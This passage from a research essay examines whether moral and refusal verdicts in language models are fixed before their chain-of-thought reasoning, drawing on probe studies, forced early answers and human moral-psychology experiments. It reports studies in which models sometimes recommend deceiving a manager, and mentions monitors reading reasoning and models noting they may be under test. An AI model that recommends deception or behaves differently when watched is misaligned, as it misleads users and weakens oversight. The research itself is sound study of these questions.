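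To find which part of the chain the verdict depended on, they cut the reasoning after each sentence and had the model write the rest ten times. In the distilled Llama model, the spread of outcomes narrowed sharply early on, often after the first sentence. Two openings with almost the same meaning could produce nearly uniform refusal in one case and nearly uniform compliance in the other. The same openings had broadly similar effects on the second model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In GPT-OSS-20B, the spread narrowed more gradually over the whole chain.

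This is mostly compatible with the results on continuation variance, even though the two seem to conflict and both papers include Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Suppose the daughter's request is one of the divided ones, with three chains of thought that always lead to refusal and two that always lead to help. For each chain $q$ is 1 or 0, so the continuation variance is zero throughout, but the standard deviation over all 25 answers is 0.49, close to the maximum of 0.5. Ri and colleagues measured how much the verdict can still change once part of a chain of thought is in place, while Yamaguchi and colleagues also measured how much it depends on which chain the model writes, so both results will appear if the first sentence of each chain fixes the verdict.

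Even the best probe on the request would get at least ten of the 25 answers in this example wrong, because the activations at the last token of the prompt are the same on every run and the probe has to make the same prediction each time. High accuracy over thousands of requests therefore means that most of them are not divided in this way, and the small standard deviations for Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B also suggest this. The gradual narrowing in GPT-OSS-20B is consistent with its low average continuation variance, because the researchers had selected the most divided requests.

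Yamaguchi and colleagues note that a model could make its decision during the reasoning and still reach the same verdict every time. Sampling more chains of thought can therefore show that a verdict was not settled at the start, but it cannot show that it was.

A verdict that depends on a chance opening is hard to see as an intuition. In Haidt's example, Anna condemns Robert because of what she has just heard about him, so her intuition is a response to the case. The model's verdict differs between runs of the same request, so nothing in the request explains the difference. But the verdict isn't the result of deliberation either, if the decisive sentence gives no reason for either verdict and a near paraphrase would have led to the opposite one.

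The closest human comparison may be the woman in Haidt's abortion example, whose intuition depends on whom she is thinking about. If she always stopped at her first thought, each reaction would be an intuition, but chance would determine which one she acted on. The distilled model seems to do something similar: it interprets the request in one of several ways at random, and its verdict and reasoning follow from that interpretation. On these requests the order claim is false, because the verdict is not settled before the reasoning begins. But nearly all of the reasoning still comes after the verdict, so most of Haidt's account still holds.

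GPT-OSS-20B looks more deliberative on its divided requests, but many small accidents of wording could together produce the same gradual narrowing. To tell whether the model is deliberating, one would have to check whether the sentences that shift the outcome are the ones that contain considerations.

### Easy questions and hard ones

Many requests in refusal tests are easy. A model that has an answer ready for these may still need to reason through harder ones, and the clearest evidence for this comes from outside ethics. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B, using two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall, whereas GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

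The researchers predicted the model's final answer at each point in its chain of thought in three ways. They applied a probe to the activations so far. They cut the reasoning off and made the model choose an option immediately. They also had another language model, the monitor, read the text so far and report which answer, if any, the first model had settled on. On MMLU-Redux, the probe was accurate from the beginning, while the monitor became as accurate only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved together.

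Boppana and colleagues summarize this as a performativity rate. They divide the chain of thought into steps of 5 percent and average the difference between the slopes of the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy across the steps. If the probe already predicts the answer accurately while the monitor's accuracy is still rising, the slopes differ and the rate is high. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The gap was smaller for GPT-OSS 120B, which scored 0.435 and 0.227. Using the forced answers in place of the probe gave the same ranking.

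"Performative" is a stronger word than the measurement supports. A writer who has made up her mind but saves her conclusion for the last paragraph would get a high score without pretending to be undecided. Some cases do look performative. On a question about the term "New World Order", the probe's confidence was above 90 percent from the first step, yet the model generated text about needing to recall the term and went through all four options three times. But on a question about Python code, the probe at first favored the answer that would be right in Python 2. Its prediction changed at about the point where the chain of thought mentioned that the question specified Python 3.

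Passages where DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered, backtracked or expressed a sudden realization were more than twice as frequent, per step, in responses where the probe was not confident throughout as in those where it was, though they occurred in both.

Researchers can test whether a model's verdict comes before its reasoning, without a probe, by forcing the model to answer early. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, made the small model Qwen3-4B answer before it had written any reasoning and again after every sentence. The tasks were answering multiple-choice and numerical questions, writing search queries and choosing software tools. On average across these tasks, the answer changed in only 32 percent of cases, and the model wrote about 760 tokens after the last change. The answer almost never changed when the model chose tools. On the multiple-choice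 questions, the model kept its initial answer about half the time.

Whether a moral verdict resembles the easy questions or the hard ones surely depends on the case. A request for help with a burglary is like a recall question, since the model was trained on many like it. A chemistry problem is hard because it has intermediate results, such as the mass of a product, that the model has to write down to use. A real dilemma might instead be hard because the relevant considerations conflict, even if all of them are available to the model at the end of the prompt. So the GPQA-Diamond results don't show that models must deliberate about hard moral questions. These results on factual questions do at least fit Haidt's view that private reasoning has an effect mainly when intuitions are weak or in conflict.

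### Decodable and decided

Being able to decode an answer from a model's activations does not necessarily mean the model has decided on it, though researchers often make this inference.

By the end of the daughter's request, the activations presumably encode that she is asking about another person's account and about security questions. If the model refuses most requests of that kind, a probe that detects the topic will predict refusal very well, even if the model works out each refusal later, sentence by sentence. A classifier trained on the text of the request would control for this, but the control in the refusal experiment used only the first token of the model's reasoning.

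Not every decision can be decoded before the model reasons. In the group-conversation task of *Why2Speak*, Qwen3-8B's decisions became decodable during the chain of thought, whereas those of a version trained to decide without reasoning were already decodable at the prompt. Yet Qwen3-8B's refusals were the easiest of any tested model's to predict at the first reasoning token, with an AUROC of 0.97 on harmful and harmless requests combined. Until someone runs the text control on refusals, it is unclear how much of the 0.97 comes from a verdict and how much from recognizing the topic.

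Even that control would not be decisive. Sion (2026) points out in *Before the Choice* that a deterministic model's activations contain no information that was not already in its input. A good enough text classifier could therefore, in principle, match any probe on the prompt. Researchers want to know how the model has organized the information and whether it uses it. Beating a simple text classifier would show that the model has done some processing relevant to the outcome, but not that it has already decided.

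A probe partway through the reasoning may also be detecting the next word. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) used a puzzle task in which a model weighs several candidates, and trained probes at the token just before Qwen3.5-4B first named a wrong one. The probes identified that candidate 97 percent of the time and the final answer 22 percent of the time, when chance was 19 percent. Over the whole response, probes could not identify the final answer until the model was about to write it.

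The researchers then looked for the same pattern in Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions with reasoning turned on, and found the reverse. The probe could read the final answer much better than the next option to be mentioned, and could read it before the model had named any option. On questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 80 percent of the time and the correct answer 12 percent of the time, so it was picking up the model's own choice rather than the correct answer. This is good evidence that the model leans toward an answer early. But Han and colleagues changed the model, the task and the type of probe together, so they can't tell which change reversed the result, and they maintain that even a strong signal does not show when a model commits to an answer.

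The information may also be present without the model using it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke the activations of a model answering true-or-false questions into a large set of features. The features that a probe relied on most overlapped only weakly with those that affected the model's output. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the output changed the model's answers far more often than deleting features that mattered only to the probe. Some early signals do affect decisions. Esakkiraja and colleagues used steering to reverse between 7 and 79 percent of decisions about using a tool, depending on the model and the test. Such a signal may still be only one influence among several.

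Most early signals seem better described as propensities. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) trained probes to predict how likely a model was to show a given behavior later, and the probes did much better than chance or a constant guess. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* proves that even an exact forecast of the outcome can't be used to predict its next revision, because any predictable revision would already be part of the forecast. So a steady forecast is not evidence that the remaining steps do nothing.

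A small experiment suggests that a model can lean toward one answer and then give another. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, told Qwen3-8B that the car wash was 100 meters away and asked whether to walk or drive there to wash the car. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. The model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs and driving in only 10. Jo examined its activations with an "activation oracle", a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In five of the six "drive" runs that Jo could examine, the oracle's output was still "walk" just before the model stated its recommendation. If the oracle was right, the model leaned toward walking until very late and then recommended driving. Six runs are very few, and the oracle was sensitive to wording. One phrasing of the question recovered 11 of 16 answers that the model was in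 the middle of giving, and another recovered 2.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, avoid probes and define commitment through the model's own probabilities. At each point before the answer appears, they calculate how probable it is that the model would now continue with the words for "yes" and with the words for "no":

$$\delta = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$$

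A $\delta$ of zero means the model has no preference, and a $\delta$ of 2 means "yes" has 88 percent of the two answers' combined probability. The model counts as committed from the first point where it prefers its final answer by at least that margin and never switches afterwards.

They applied this to Qwen3-4B-Instruct on simple arithmetic tasks, where it wrote a few lines before its answer. The preference became stable 17 to 31 tokens before the answer was readable, depending on the task. This seems to support the order claim, but how strongly depends on how much working the model had already written. When the task was to say whether the sum of four numbers was even, the preference was stable from about token 26 and the answer appeared at about token 43, so the model had already written more than half of its working. When the task was to say which of two sums was larger, the preference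 was stable after only five or six tokens, perhaps because one can often guess the answer from the size of the numbers. The model was right every time about even sums and 84 percent of the time about the comparison. When it was wrong, its preference had usually settled on the wrong answer before that answer was readable.

This definition is the most exact one available, but it can be applied only once the final answer is known, and it requires a list of the words that would count as each answer. "Yes" and "no" are easy to list, but refusals come in hundreds of wordings and can be hard to distinguish from partial help. To apply the definition to the daughter's request, one must first decide what counts as a refusal. Zhang and colleagues also do not claim to have measured belief, and steering $\delta$ up or down did not reliably change the model's answer.

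All the direct evidence on refusals comes from small models. The main results cover models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, and the only larger one, Qwen3-32B, appears in a single supplementary analysis of the distance between activations. The tests on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B used factual questions. None of these studies tested whether the verdict comes before the reasoning when a model with more than 32 billion parameters refuses a request or makes a moral judgment. Nor did any test this on the leading commercial models, whose activations outsiders can't read.

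Results on factual questions give some reason to expect larger models to reach verdicts earlier. Within the DeepSeek-R1 family, Boppana and colleagues could generally decode answers to MMLU-Redux questions earlier as model size increased. Decoding accuracy started near chance for the 1.5-billion-parameter version but was high almost immediately for the full model. Training may matter just as much as size. The model whose verdict often depended on its first sentence had learned to reason by imitating another model's chains of thought, while GPT-OSS-20B had learned partly through reinforcement learning, but the two also differ in size. Ri and colleagues found that two methods of safety training on chains of thought from other sources made the first-token probe less accurate, lowering its AUROC by 0.11 on average. How early a verdict can be decoded therefore depends partly on training, which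 developers can change.

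## Whether reasoning changes moral verdicts

To test the claim that reasoning seldom changes moral verdicts, researchers can collect one verdict before the reasoning and another after it, then count how often the two differ. Psychologists have done this with people, and it is easy to do with models whose reasoning can be turned off.

### Two answers from one person

In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save five people from a runaway trolley is to push a stranger in front of it. According to Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, the judgment that pushing is wrong comes from a fast emotional reaction, while the utilitarian judgment that pushing is right comes from slower reasoning about harms and benefits. The theory predicts that most people who end up in favor of pushing first feel that it is wrong and then reason their way past that feeling.

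To test whether reasoning changes moral verdicts, Bago and De Neys (2018), in *The intuitive greater good*, had participants judge each dilemma twice. They first answered under time pressure while keeping a visual pattern in memory, which left them little capacity for reasoning. Immediately afterwards, they answered the same question again with no memory task and as much time as they wanted.

About 84 percent of the final utilitarian answers repeated the participant's first answer. The figure for final answers against sacrificing anyone was almost the same, so people changed their verdict only about one time in six. This contradicts the idea that utilitarian verdicts usually come from correcting an intuition. The two psychologists and a colleague later got a similar result with economic games, in which most selfish and most generous choices repeated the participant's hurried first answer.

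Whether one in six counts as "seldom" is debatable. The figure could be too low, because people who have just given an answer may want to look consistent and so hide a change of mind, though Bago and De Neys cite a pretest in which people answered only once as evidence against this. It could also be too high, because some people would change their answer when asked again even without thinking further, or because they had misread the question in their hurry. Having a separate group answer twice under time pressure would show how many such changes to subtract.

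The participants also had nothing new to think about. When Paxton, Ungar and Greene gave people an argument, extra time did make a difference, but only if the argument was strong.

Most other experiments compare the average verdicts of people who answer quickly and people who answer slowly, and their results are mixed. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* reports utilitarian judgments in 48.6 percent of dilemmas under time pressure and 45.3 percent after a delay, a difference that could easily be due to chance with about 1,100 participants. In *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022) found a larger drop among 119 Japanese students, from 52.9 percent for quick judgments to 43.7 percent for considered ones and 37.0 percent after a group discussion. Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues (2020) argue in *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas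 Across Diverse Measures* that reasoning makes utilitarian judgments more likely. According to *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, some studies find that the effect of time pressure depends on whether killing one person saves five or 500.

The memory task may also bias the first answers. *Conflicting Evidence against a Dual-Process Theory of Moral Judgement* cites experiments by Gawronski and colleagues in which such tasks made people more reluctant to act. If so, the hurried participants in Bago and De Neys's experiments should have given fewer utilitarian answers than they did, since the utilitarian option usually requires acting. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* reports nearly the opposite of Gawronski's result, that people under load made more utilitarian choices when the dilemma called for action, so all of these findings are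 hard to reconcile.

The two-answer design, which records each person's verdict before and after reasoning, is still more useful for testing the claim that reasoning has no effect on moral verdicts. Group averages show only the net effect, so if a tenth of people switched in each direction, the average would not change.

De Neys has since argued, in *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking*, that the basic mistake is to assume that only deliberation can produce one of the two answers. In his reply, *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), Greene concedes that these dilemmas do not set a fast process against a slow one, but maintains, mainly on evidence from patients with brain damage, that they involve distinct emotional and rational processes. If both verdicts can come to mind intuitively, even the people who changed their answer may have moved from one intuition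 to another, which Haidt's model includes as private reflection.

### Turning a model's reasoning off and on

The closest parallel in models is an experiment in Madur's *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026). Five models judged 100 scenarios, including trolley problems, taboo acts and current policy questions, with reasoning turned off and then on. Each response had to begin with a verdict, then name the ethical framework behind it from a list of six, and then give two or three sentences of reasons. With reasoning off, a model therefore had to give its verdict before writing any reasons. Madur collected three responses per scenario in each mode and compared the majorities.

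| Model | Average reasoning tokens | Scenarios where the verdict changed | Scenarios where the framework changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

These verdicts seem more stable than people's. They are also more stable than the refusals in Ri and colleagues' test, where turning reasoning off changed the majority outcome for 3 to 30 percent of requests. But 33 tokens is a sentence or two, so the result for Claude is weak evidence of what deliberation would do. Gemini's reasoning can't be turned off completely, so Madur compared its minimal setting with its low one. Many of the scenarios are also textbook cases whose usual answers the models have probably seen in training.

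Some of the changes may also come from random variation between responses rather than from reasoning. If a model called an act permissible 60 percent of the time in both modes, the majority of three responses would still differ between the modes 46 percent of the time. Within a single mode, the three verdicts disagreed on up to seven of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model and mode, which is close to the number of changes attributed to reasoning. As with the human experiment, it would help to run the same mode twice and count how often the majority changes.

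Most of the changes were on scenarios where the models already disagreed without reasoning. All five models gave the same majority verdict without reasoning on 79 scenarios. At least one model disagreed with the rest on the other 21, which included the footbridge, consensual cannibalism and the sale of body parts. Madur's figures imply 25 changed verdicts in total, of which 21 were on the disputed scenarios. Models therefore changed their verdicts about 20 percent of the time on those scenarios, compared with 1 percent on the agreed ones, where each of the four changes produced a single dissenter. Haidt would predict this pattern if disagreement between models is a sign of weak intuitions, but chance would also produce it if the models were simply less steady on the disputed scenarios.

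Reasoning seemed to bring the models closer together on the disputed scenarios. Of the ten pairs of models, an average of 5.4 agreed without reasoning and 6.7 with it. Madur calls this suggestive because it would not remain statistically significant after correcting for the roughly 20 comparisons in the paper. A second run without reasoning would probably have shown more agreement too, because Madur picked these scenarios for the models' disagreement without reasoning, and some of that disagreement was presumably chance.

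In all five models the framework changed more often than the verdict, which fits the idea that the verdict is fixed and the justifications are interchangeable. But six framework labels leave more room for variation than two verdicts, and the labels also varied more than the verdicts within a single mode, on 4 to 22 scenarios. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) found that the dominant framework changed between consecutive stages of a model's reasoning 55 to 58 percent of the time. Their scoring model divided 100 points among five frameworks at each stage, and the leading framework most often got only about 35, so a small shift in emphasis could count as a change of framework.

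Huang and colleagues also found evidence that the form of reasoning can affect verdicts. Six models agreed with the benchmarks' moral labels 53.8 percent of the time when they answered freely and 60.8 percent when they worked through four set stages. When the models had to stick to one framework, the stages did not improve agreement. The seven-point gain means that at least 7 percent of the verdicts changed, and possibly many more, since some changes will have been for the worse.

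*Assessing Behavioral Effects of Reasoning (or the lack of) in LLMs*, presented at a 2025 workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, compared fast, intuition-like answers with explicitly reasoned ones on taboo dilemmas, trolley problems and conflicts between principles for AI. The fast answers were closer to human intuitions. With reasoning, models tended to favor the best outcome or a rule, sometimes at the expense of autonomy or privacy. However, a model prompted for an intuition may produce what its training text presents as a typical human gut reaction, so the prompt itself could account for some of the match with human intuitions. Madur used the same prompt in both modes, which avoids this problem.

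### Why reasoning made models more honest

In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) found that deliberation shifted models' recommendations in a consistent direction. They gave models dilemmas in which being honest meant losing something. In one, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis, and a user who corrects the mistake will lose a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The model had to recommend either honesty or deception, immediately or after deliberating for a set number of sentences.

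Models favored honesty about 80 percent of the time when they had to answer at once. Deliberation made honest recommendations more likely in every model family, and longer deliberation generally had a larger effect. Deliberation seems to have the opposite effect on people, since time pressure made them more honest in the experiments that Yuan and colleagues cite.

The researchers tested whether the models had talked themselves into honesty, as one would expect. They took chains of thought from Gemma 3, a 27-billion-parameter model, cut off any part that gave away the recommendation, and had another model predict the recommendation from the rest. It correctly identified about 97 percent of the chains that ended in honesty but only 53 percent of those that ended in deception. Many of the chains that ended in deception read like balanced surveys of both options.

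The text reveals more than Yuan and colleagues suggest when they describe the 53 percent as no better than chance and conclude that the content can't fully explain the effect. A predictor with these scores labels 53 percent of the deceptive chains "deceptive" but only 3 percent of the honest ones. In a sample with equal numbers of each, it is therefore right about 95 percent of the time when it predicts deception. The deceptive recommendation can be predicted from the content in about half the cases where it occurs, but not in the rest.

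In their proposed geometric explanation, the activations that lead to deceptive answers occupy small, scattered regions, while those that lead to honest answers occupy a large, connected one. Writing a long chain of thought moves the activations around, and they are more likely to leave a small region than a large one. On this account, almost any deliberation would favor honesty, whatever its content, so a model could switch to an honest answer without having found a reason to.

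Part of the evidence for this is that rewording the dilemma, sampling another chain of thought or adding random noise to the activations reversed deceptive answers much more often than honest ones. But any strong tendency toward honesty would produce this pattern. If every answer were an independent draw with an 80 percent chance of being honest, a repeat would reverse 80 percent of deceptive answers and 20 percent of honest ones.

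In a second, more direct test of the geometry, the researchers moved step by step between the activations at the end of two chains of thought that had led to the same choice. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the choice stayed the same along all 192 paths between honest endings, but along only 161 of 192 paths between deceptive ones. A small Qwen model showed no such gap until the researchers added noise, and then only a slight one.

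If the geometric account is even partly right, a change of verdict after reasoning doesn't show that the reasons changed it. The claim that reasoning has no effect on verdicts would be false of these models, but Haidt's doubts about the power of private argument would still apply to them.

### Replacing the reasoning

A more forceful test replaces the model's chain of thought with one that argues for the other side. *MOREBENCH* (2025), a collection of moral dilemmas with criteria for good reasoning about them, includes such an experiment on 30 cases, each with two possible actions. Experts in moral philosophy wrote an argument of about 500 words for each action. The researchers recorded which action each of three models chose after its own reasoning, then replaced that reasoning with an expert's argument and had the model choose again.

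An argument for the opposite action changed 80.7 to 92.3 percent of choices, depending on the model. An expert's argument for the action the model had already chosen changed only 1.3 to 9.3 percent, so the large effect did not come merely from replacing the model's own words with a stranger's. (The paper is inconsistent on two details. Its table has 9.6 in place of 9.3, and lists GPT-5-mini as the third model where the text has a Qwen model.)

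This result is compatible with the low rates of change in Madur's experiment. A model may nearly always follow its chain of thought and still seldom change its verdict, if the chains it writes seldom argue against its first leaning. Switching the reasoning off and on shows how often it changes a verdict in ordinary use, while the swap shows only whether it can.

*MOREBENCH* takes the result as a sign that chains of thought are faithful in moral cases. The experiment can't establish that, because each expert was writing in support of a particular action, and a model could ignore 490 words of argument and repeat the recommendation. Models don't follow all inserted text, though. In *Verbalised evaluation awareness in language models*, adding or removing remarks in which a model notes that it may be undergoing a test had little effect on behavior, including on moral questions. But such remarks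 don't recommend a verdict, so this finding doesn't show whether the models in the swap test followed the arguments or the conclusions.

One could test whether reasoning changes a model's verdict by varying the reasons and the stated conclusion separately. In the case of the daughter and her late father's email account, one set of reasons might favor helping: she is his heir, she already knows most of the answers, and the insurance papers may be nowhere else. Another set might favor refusing: nobody can confirm who she is, and his correspondents expected privacy. Each set would appear once with "So I should help her get in" at the end, once with "So I should refuse", and once with no conclusion. If the model helps whenever the stated conclusion is to help, even after the reasons for refusing, it is following the conclusion. If it follows the reasons even when the conclusion contradicts them,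 the reasons have some influence of their own.

A one-sided list makes it obvious which verdict the writer favors, even without a conclusion. The experiment therefore needs bad arguments too, such as that the daughter should get access because her father's favorite color was blue. If this sways a model as much as the point about inheritance, the model is responding to which side the text favors rather than how good its arguments are. All the versions should be equally long and similar in style, since *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) treats length and style as possible separate influences.

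Much of the material for this control already exists. The *MOREBENCH* experts wrote arguments of low, medium and high quality for one action in each of the 30 cases. Inserting all three would repeat with models the comparison of strong and weak arguments that Paxton, Ungar and Greene made with people.

### Reasons before and after the choice

Another way to test whether reasoning changes a model's moral verdicts is to have the model choose before it reasons. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave a wide range of models 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the car can save only one of two people or groups. The models reasoned step by step before choosing in one condition, and chose first and then explained their choice in the other.

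When one group was larger, models saved it more often if they reasoned before choosing. Their average score was 0.79, compared with 0.64 when they chose first, on a scale where 1 means always saving the larger group. Reasoning therefore affected a substantial share of verdicts in these dilemmas. Madur's rates were much lower, possibly because Samway and colleagues included many small and older models. The dilemmas may also matter, because few textbooks cover questions such as whether a car should save one doctor or five criminals.

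The reasons changed too. A separate model sorted them into consequentialist reasons, which appeal to outcomes, and deontological reasons, which appeal to duties, rights or fairness. The consequentialist share was 5 percentage points higher than the deontological share in reasoning written before the choice, and 23 points higher in explanations written after it.

Models saved more people when they referred less to outcomes. The way reasons were classified partly explains this pattern. "Consequentialist" reasons included a person's future contribution to society, which can justify saving one doctor over five criminals. "Deontological" reasons included the equal worth of every life, and models that often cited this also tended to save the larger group. Samway and colleagues suggest that a model forced to choose before reasoning relies on associations from its training, such as the status of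 doctors, and then justifies the choice by its outcomes.

They also compared the reasons each model gave with how often it saved the larger group. The two were more closely related when the reasons came before the choice. This supports the view that reasoning before a choice can affect it, but the correlation is across models. Models that often mention the number of lives tend to save more of them, which doesn't show that mentioning the number decided any particular case.

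The difference in reasons is also weaker evidence of rationalization than it appears, because the models were often explaining different choices. Someone who saves the doctor will talk about doctors, whether she thought of that reason before or after choosing. A fairer test would be whether a model's reasons still differed in the dilemmas where it made the same choice in both orders.

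## Moral dumbfounding: keeping a verdict without reasons for it

In a 2000 study, Haidt and two colleagues challenged people's reasons for their moral verdicts and found that many kept their verdict even after admitting that they could not defend it. They called this moral dumbfounding, defined as "the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a judgment without supporting reasons". If a verdict rests on reasons, people should give it up when they lose those reasons.

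Later researchers mostly ignore the stubbornness and puzzlement, and call anyone dumbfounded who keeps a moral judgment but can't give a reason for it. Haidt told Sommers (2005) in an interview that some participants were not puzzled. They said calmly that they couldn't explain it and the act was just wrong, and the student who ran the experiment called them "comfortably dumbfounded".

"Without supporting reasons" could mean that someone has no reasons, that she has some but can't put them into words, or that she gave some and the experimenter rejected them. Only the first is a serious problem for the view that moral judgments come from reasons. In the second case, her reasons may still explain her judgment, just as a grammatical rule may explain why a native speaker hears a sentence as ungrammatical even if she can't state the rule.

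### The original interviews

Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000), in *Moral dumbfounding*, gave about 30 undergraduates at the University of Virginia five tasks. Two were stories about taboo acts that the researchers had written to be harmless. In one, the siblings Julie and Mark have sex using two forms of contraception and feel closer afterwards. In the other, a woman who works in a pathology lab cooks and eats a piece of a body donated for research. Two more tasks were unpleasant but not moral: drinking juice after the experimenter had dipped a sterilized cockroach in it, and signing a paper that sold one's soul for two dollars, with a note that it was not a binding contract. The fifth task, Kohlberg's dilemma about Heinz and the drug, served as the comparison because the researchers expected it to encourage reasoning.

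The interviewer asked for a judgment and the reasons for it, then argued against whatever the participant said. If a participant condemned Julie and Mark, the interviewer mainly replied that the two had done no harm and that an act isn't wrong just because it is disgusting. After each task, participants rated how confused, irritated and confident they felt, and how much they had relied on a gut feeling.

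At first, 20 percent of participants said that what Julie and Mark did was OK, and by the end 32 percent did. Twenty-three participants said at some point that they thought the siblings' act was wrong but couldn't explain why. Eleven said this about the cannibalism story and only two about the Heinz dilemma. Since only about 21 people still condemned the siblings at the end, a few seem to have changed their verdict after running out of reasons, which is consistent with the view that reasoning can affect moral judgment.

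The researchers also repeated the design with half of the participants doing a distracting task. *Moral Dumbfounding*, a set of lecture notes, quotes Haidt and Björklund's later summary, which says that the distraction increased dumbfounding but did not change people's judgments or make them easier to persuade. Haidt's theory predicts this result if reasoning only supplies the justifications. But the 2000 manuscript doesn't report this second study. Dumbfounding became one of the best-known findings in moral psychology on the basis of a few dozen interviews, and the manuscript never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. It circulated unpublished, and Lund University issued it as a report.

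### Whether people believe the story

The most damaging criticism is that participants had a good reason to condemn Julie and Mark, because they didn't believe the siblings would be fine. In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) first asked 24 students to rate how believable they found the story's assurances, from 0 to 100. The average rating was 83 for the claim that the siblings would keep their secret, but only 25 for the claim that their relationship would not suffer, and 20 for the claim that there would be no bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them.

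The researchers then repeated the interview with 28 students, of whom 21 condemned the act. Students could pick reasons from a printed list and add their own. After the interviewer insisted that no harm had occurred or would occur, the average number of listed reasons fell from 2.0 to 0.3. Nobody who heard this argument changed their verdict, and 15 of the 21 chose an option saying that they had no strong reason but just felt the act was wrong, so by the usual signs they were dumbfounded. Yet when asked directly, all 21 said they could not believe that the act would have no bad consequences. Most of those confronted with this inconsistency said they had felt pressure to drop their reasons, or had assumed they were supposed to answer as if there were no harm.

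Seven of the ten students who had said that incest is simply against the rules later said they had no strong reason, although "no harm was done" does not answer that objection. This is strong evidence against treating such an admission as a sign that someone has no reasons.

To estimate how often people really lack reasons, Royzman and colleagues surveyed another 53 students several times over a semester. Only 14 both accepted that Julie and Mark had come to no harm and agreed that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of the 14 had nevertheless condemned the siblings. In follow-up interviews, one withdrew her judgment, one gave up the principle about harm, and one explained that he had only meant to report what society thinks. The fourth kept his verdict and could not or would not resolve the contradiction. The researchers put the rate of dumbfounding at one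 in 53.

That denominator may make dumbfounding look rarer than it is, because it includes 39 people who had a reason to condemn the siblings and so could not have counted as dumbfounded. Of the other 14, 29 percent condemned the siblings, or 21 percent if the man who was only reporting a norm is not counted as condemning them. The published figures imply that about 82 percent of the 39 who had a reason condemned the siblings. People's verdicts were thus closely related to their beliefs about harm and rules, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that reasons play no part in moral judgment.

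But someone may condemn the siblings first and infer from this that they are bound to suffer for what they did. Royzman and colleagues accept that people quickly infer harm from wrongness, but reply that a belief formed this way is still sincere and still a reason. Their reply rebuts the charge that participants had no reasons, but not Haidt's more important claim that the reasons came after the verdict.

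The lecture notes raise a different objection, that Royzman and colleagues left out the Heinz dilemma. The original prediction was that harmless taboos would produce more dumbfounding than a dilemma involving harm, and a study without such a dilemma can't test it. The objection is right, but including Heinz would not have settled the matter, because people would also be more confused and withdraw more reasons when they don't believe a story's assurances than when they take the story at face value.

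### A reason the interviewer never answered

Even people who accept that no harm occurred may think that the siblings took a bad risk. *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding* (Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2019) compares Julie and Mark to a drunk driver who gets home safely. People condemn the driver because he could have killed someone, and the fact that he didn't doesn't answer their objection.

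In their first experiment, 238 people read about the cannibalism and a version of Julie and Mark in which the two are first cousins. Readers who saw a greater risk of harm in an act judged it more wrong, with correlations of 0.64 for the cousins and 0.42 for the cannibalism. Later experiments found similar correlations for other taboo acts, but in five of the six stories, disgust was more closely related than risk to judgments of wrongness.

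Correlations don't show which factor caused the judgments, so the researchers ran an experiment with 636 people, each of whom read one of the two stories. Some then read about three ways the act could have gone badly, such as the contraception failing. Others read about three irrelevant differences, such as the cousins traveling in Switzerland. On a seven-point scale, the reminder of possible harms raised the average wrongness rating from 4.57 to 5.04 for the cousins and from 6.11 to 6.46 for the cannibalism.

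So people respond to at least one reason that the interviewer's argument doesn't rebut. But the effect is small, and even people who had read only about irrelevant differences strongly condemned the cannibalism. They may have thought of the risks unprompted, or something else may account for most of the condemnation. Participants didn't have to defend a verdict and weren't told that the act carried no risk, so the results offer an explanation of dumbfounding, but they don't show whether it would disappear if the risk were removed.

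Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, suggest that dumbfounded people may have a reason that is even harder to state because it is so broad. The two anthropologists worked in Madagascar, where people say that incest ruins crops and overturns canoes. When they asked why, people gave many answers, but none explained how one act could do so much. Astuti and Bloch think that incest brings to mind a world in which no rule of kinship holds, and that American students may be dumbfounded for the same reason.

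### The effect in later studies

McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017), in *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, tried to establish how often dumbfounding occurs and how to measure it. They used four scenarios and counted two responses as signs of dumbfounding, admitting to having no reason and giving an unsupported declaration such as "it's just wrong". In interviews, the rates were 17 percent for admissions and 9 percent for declarations. When participants answered on a computer, 20 percent of a student sample and 16 percent of an online sample selected an admission from the options given. Including declarations that people typed in their own words raised these figures to 32 and 24 percent.

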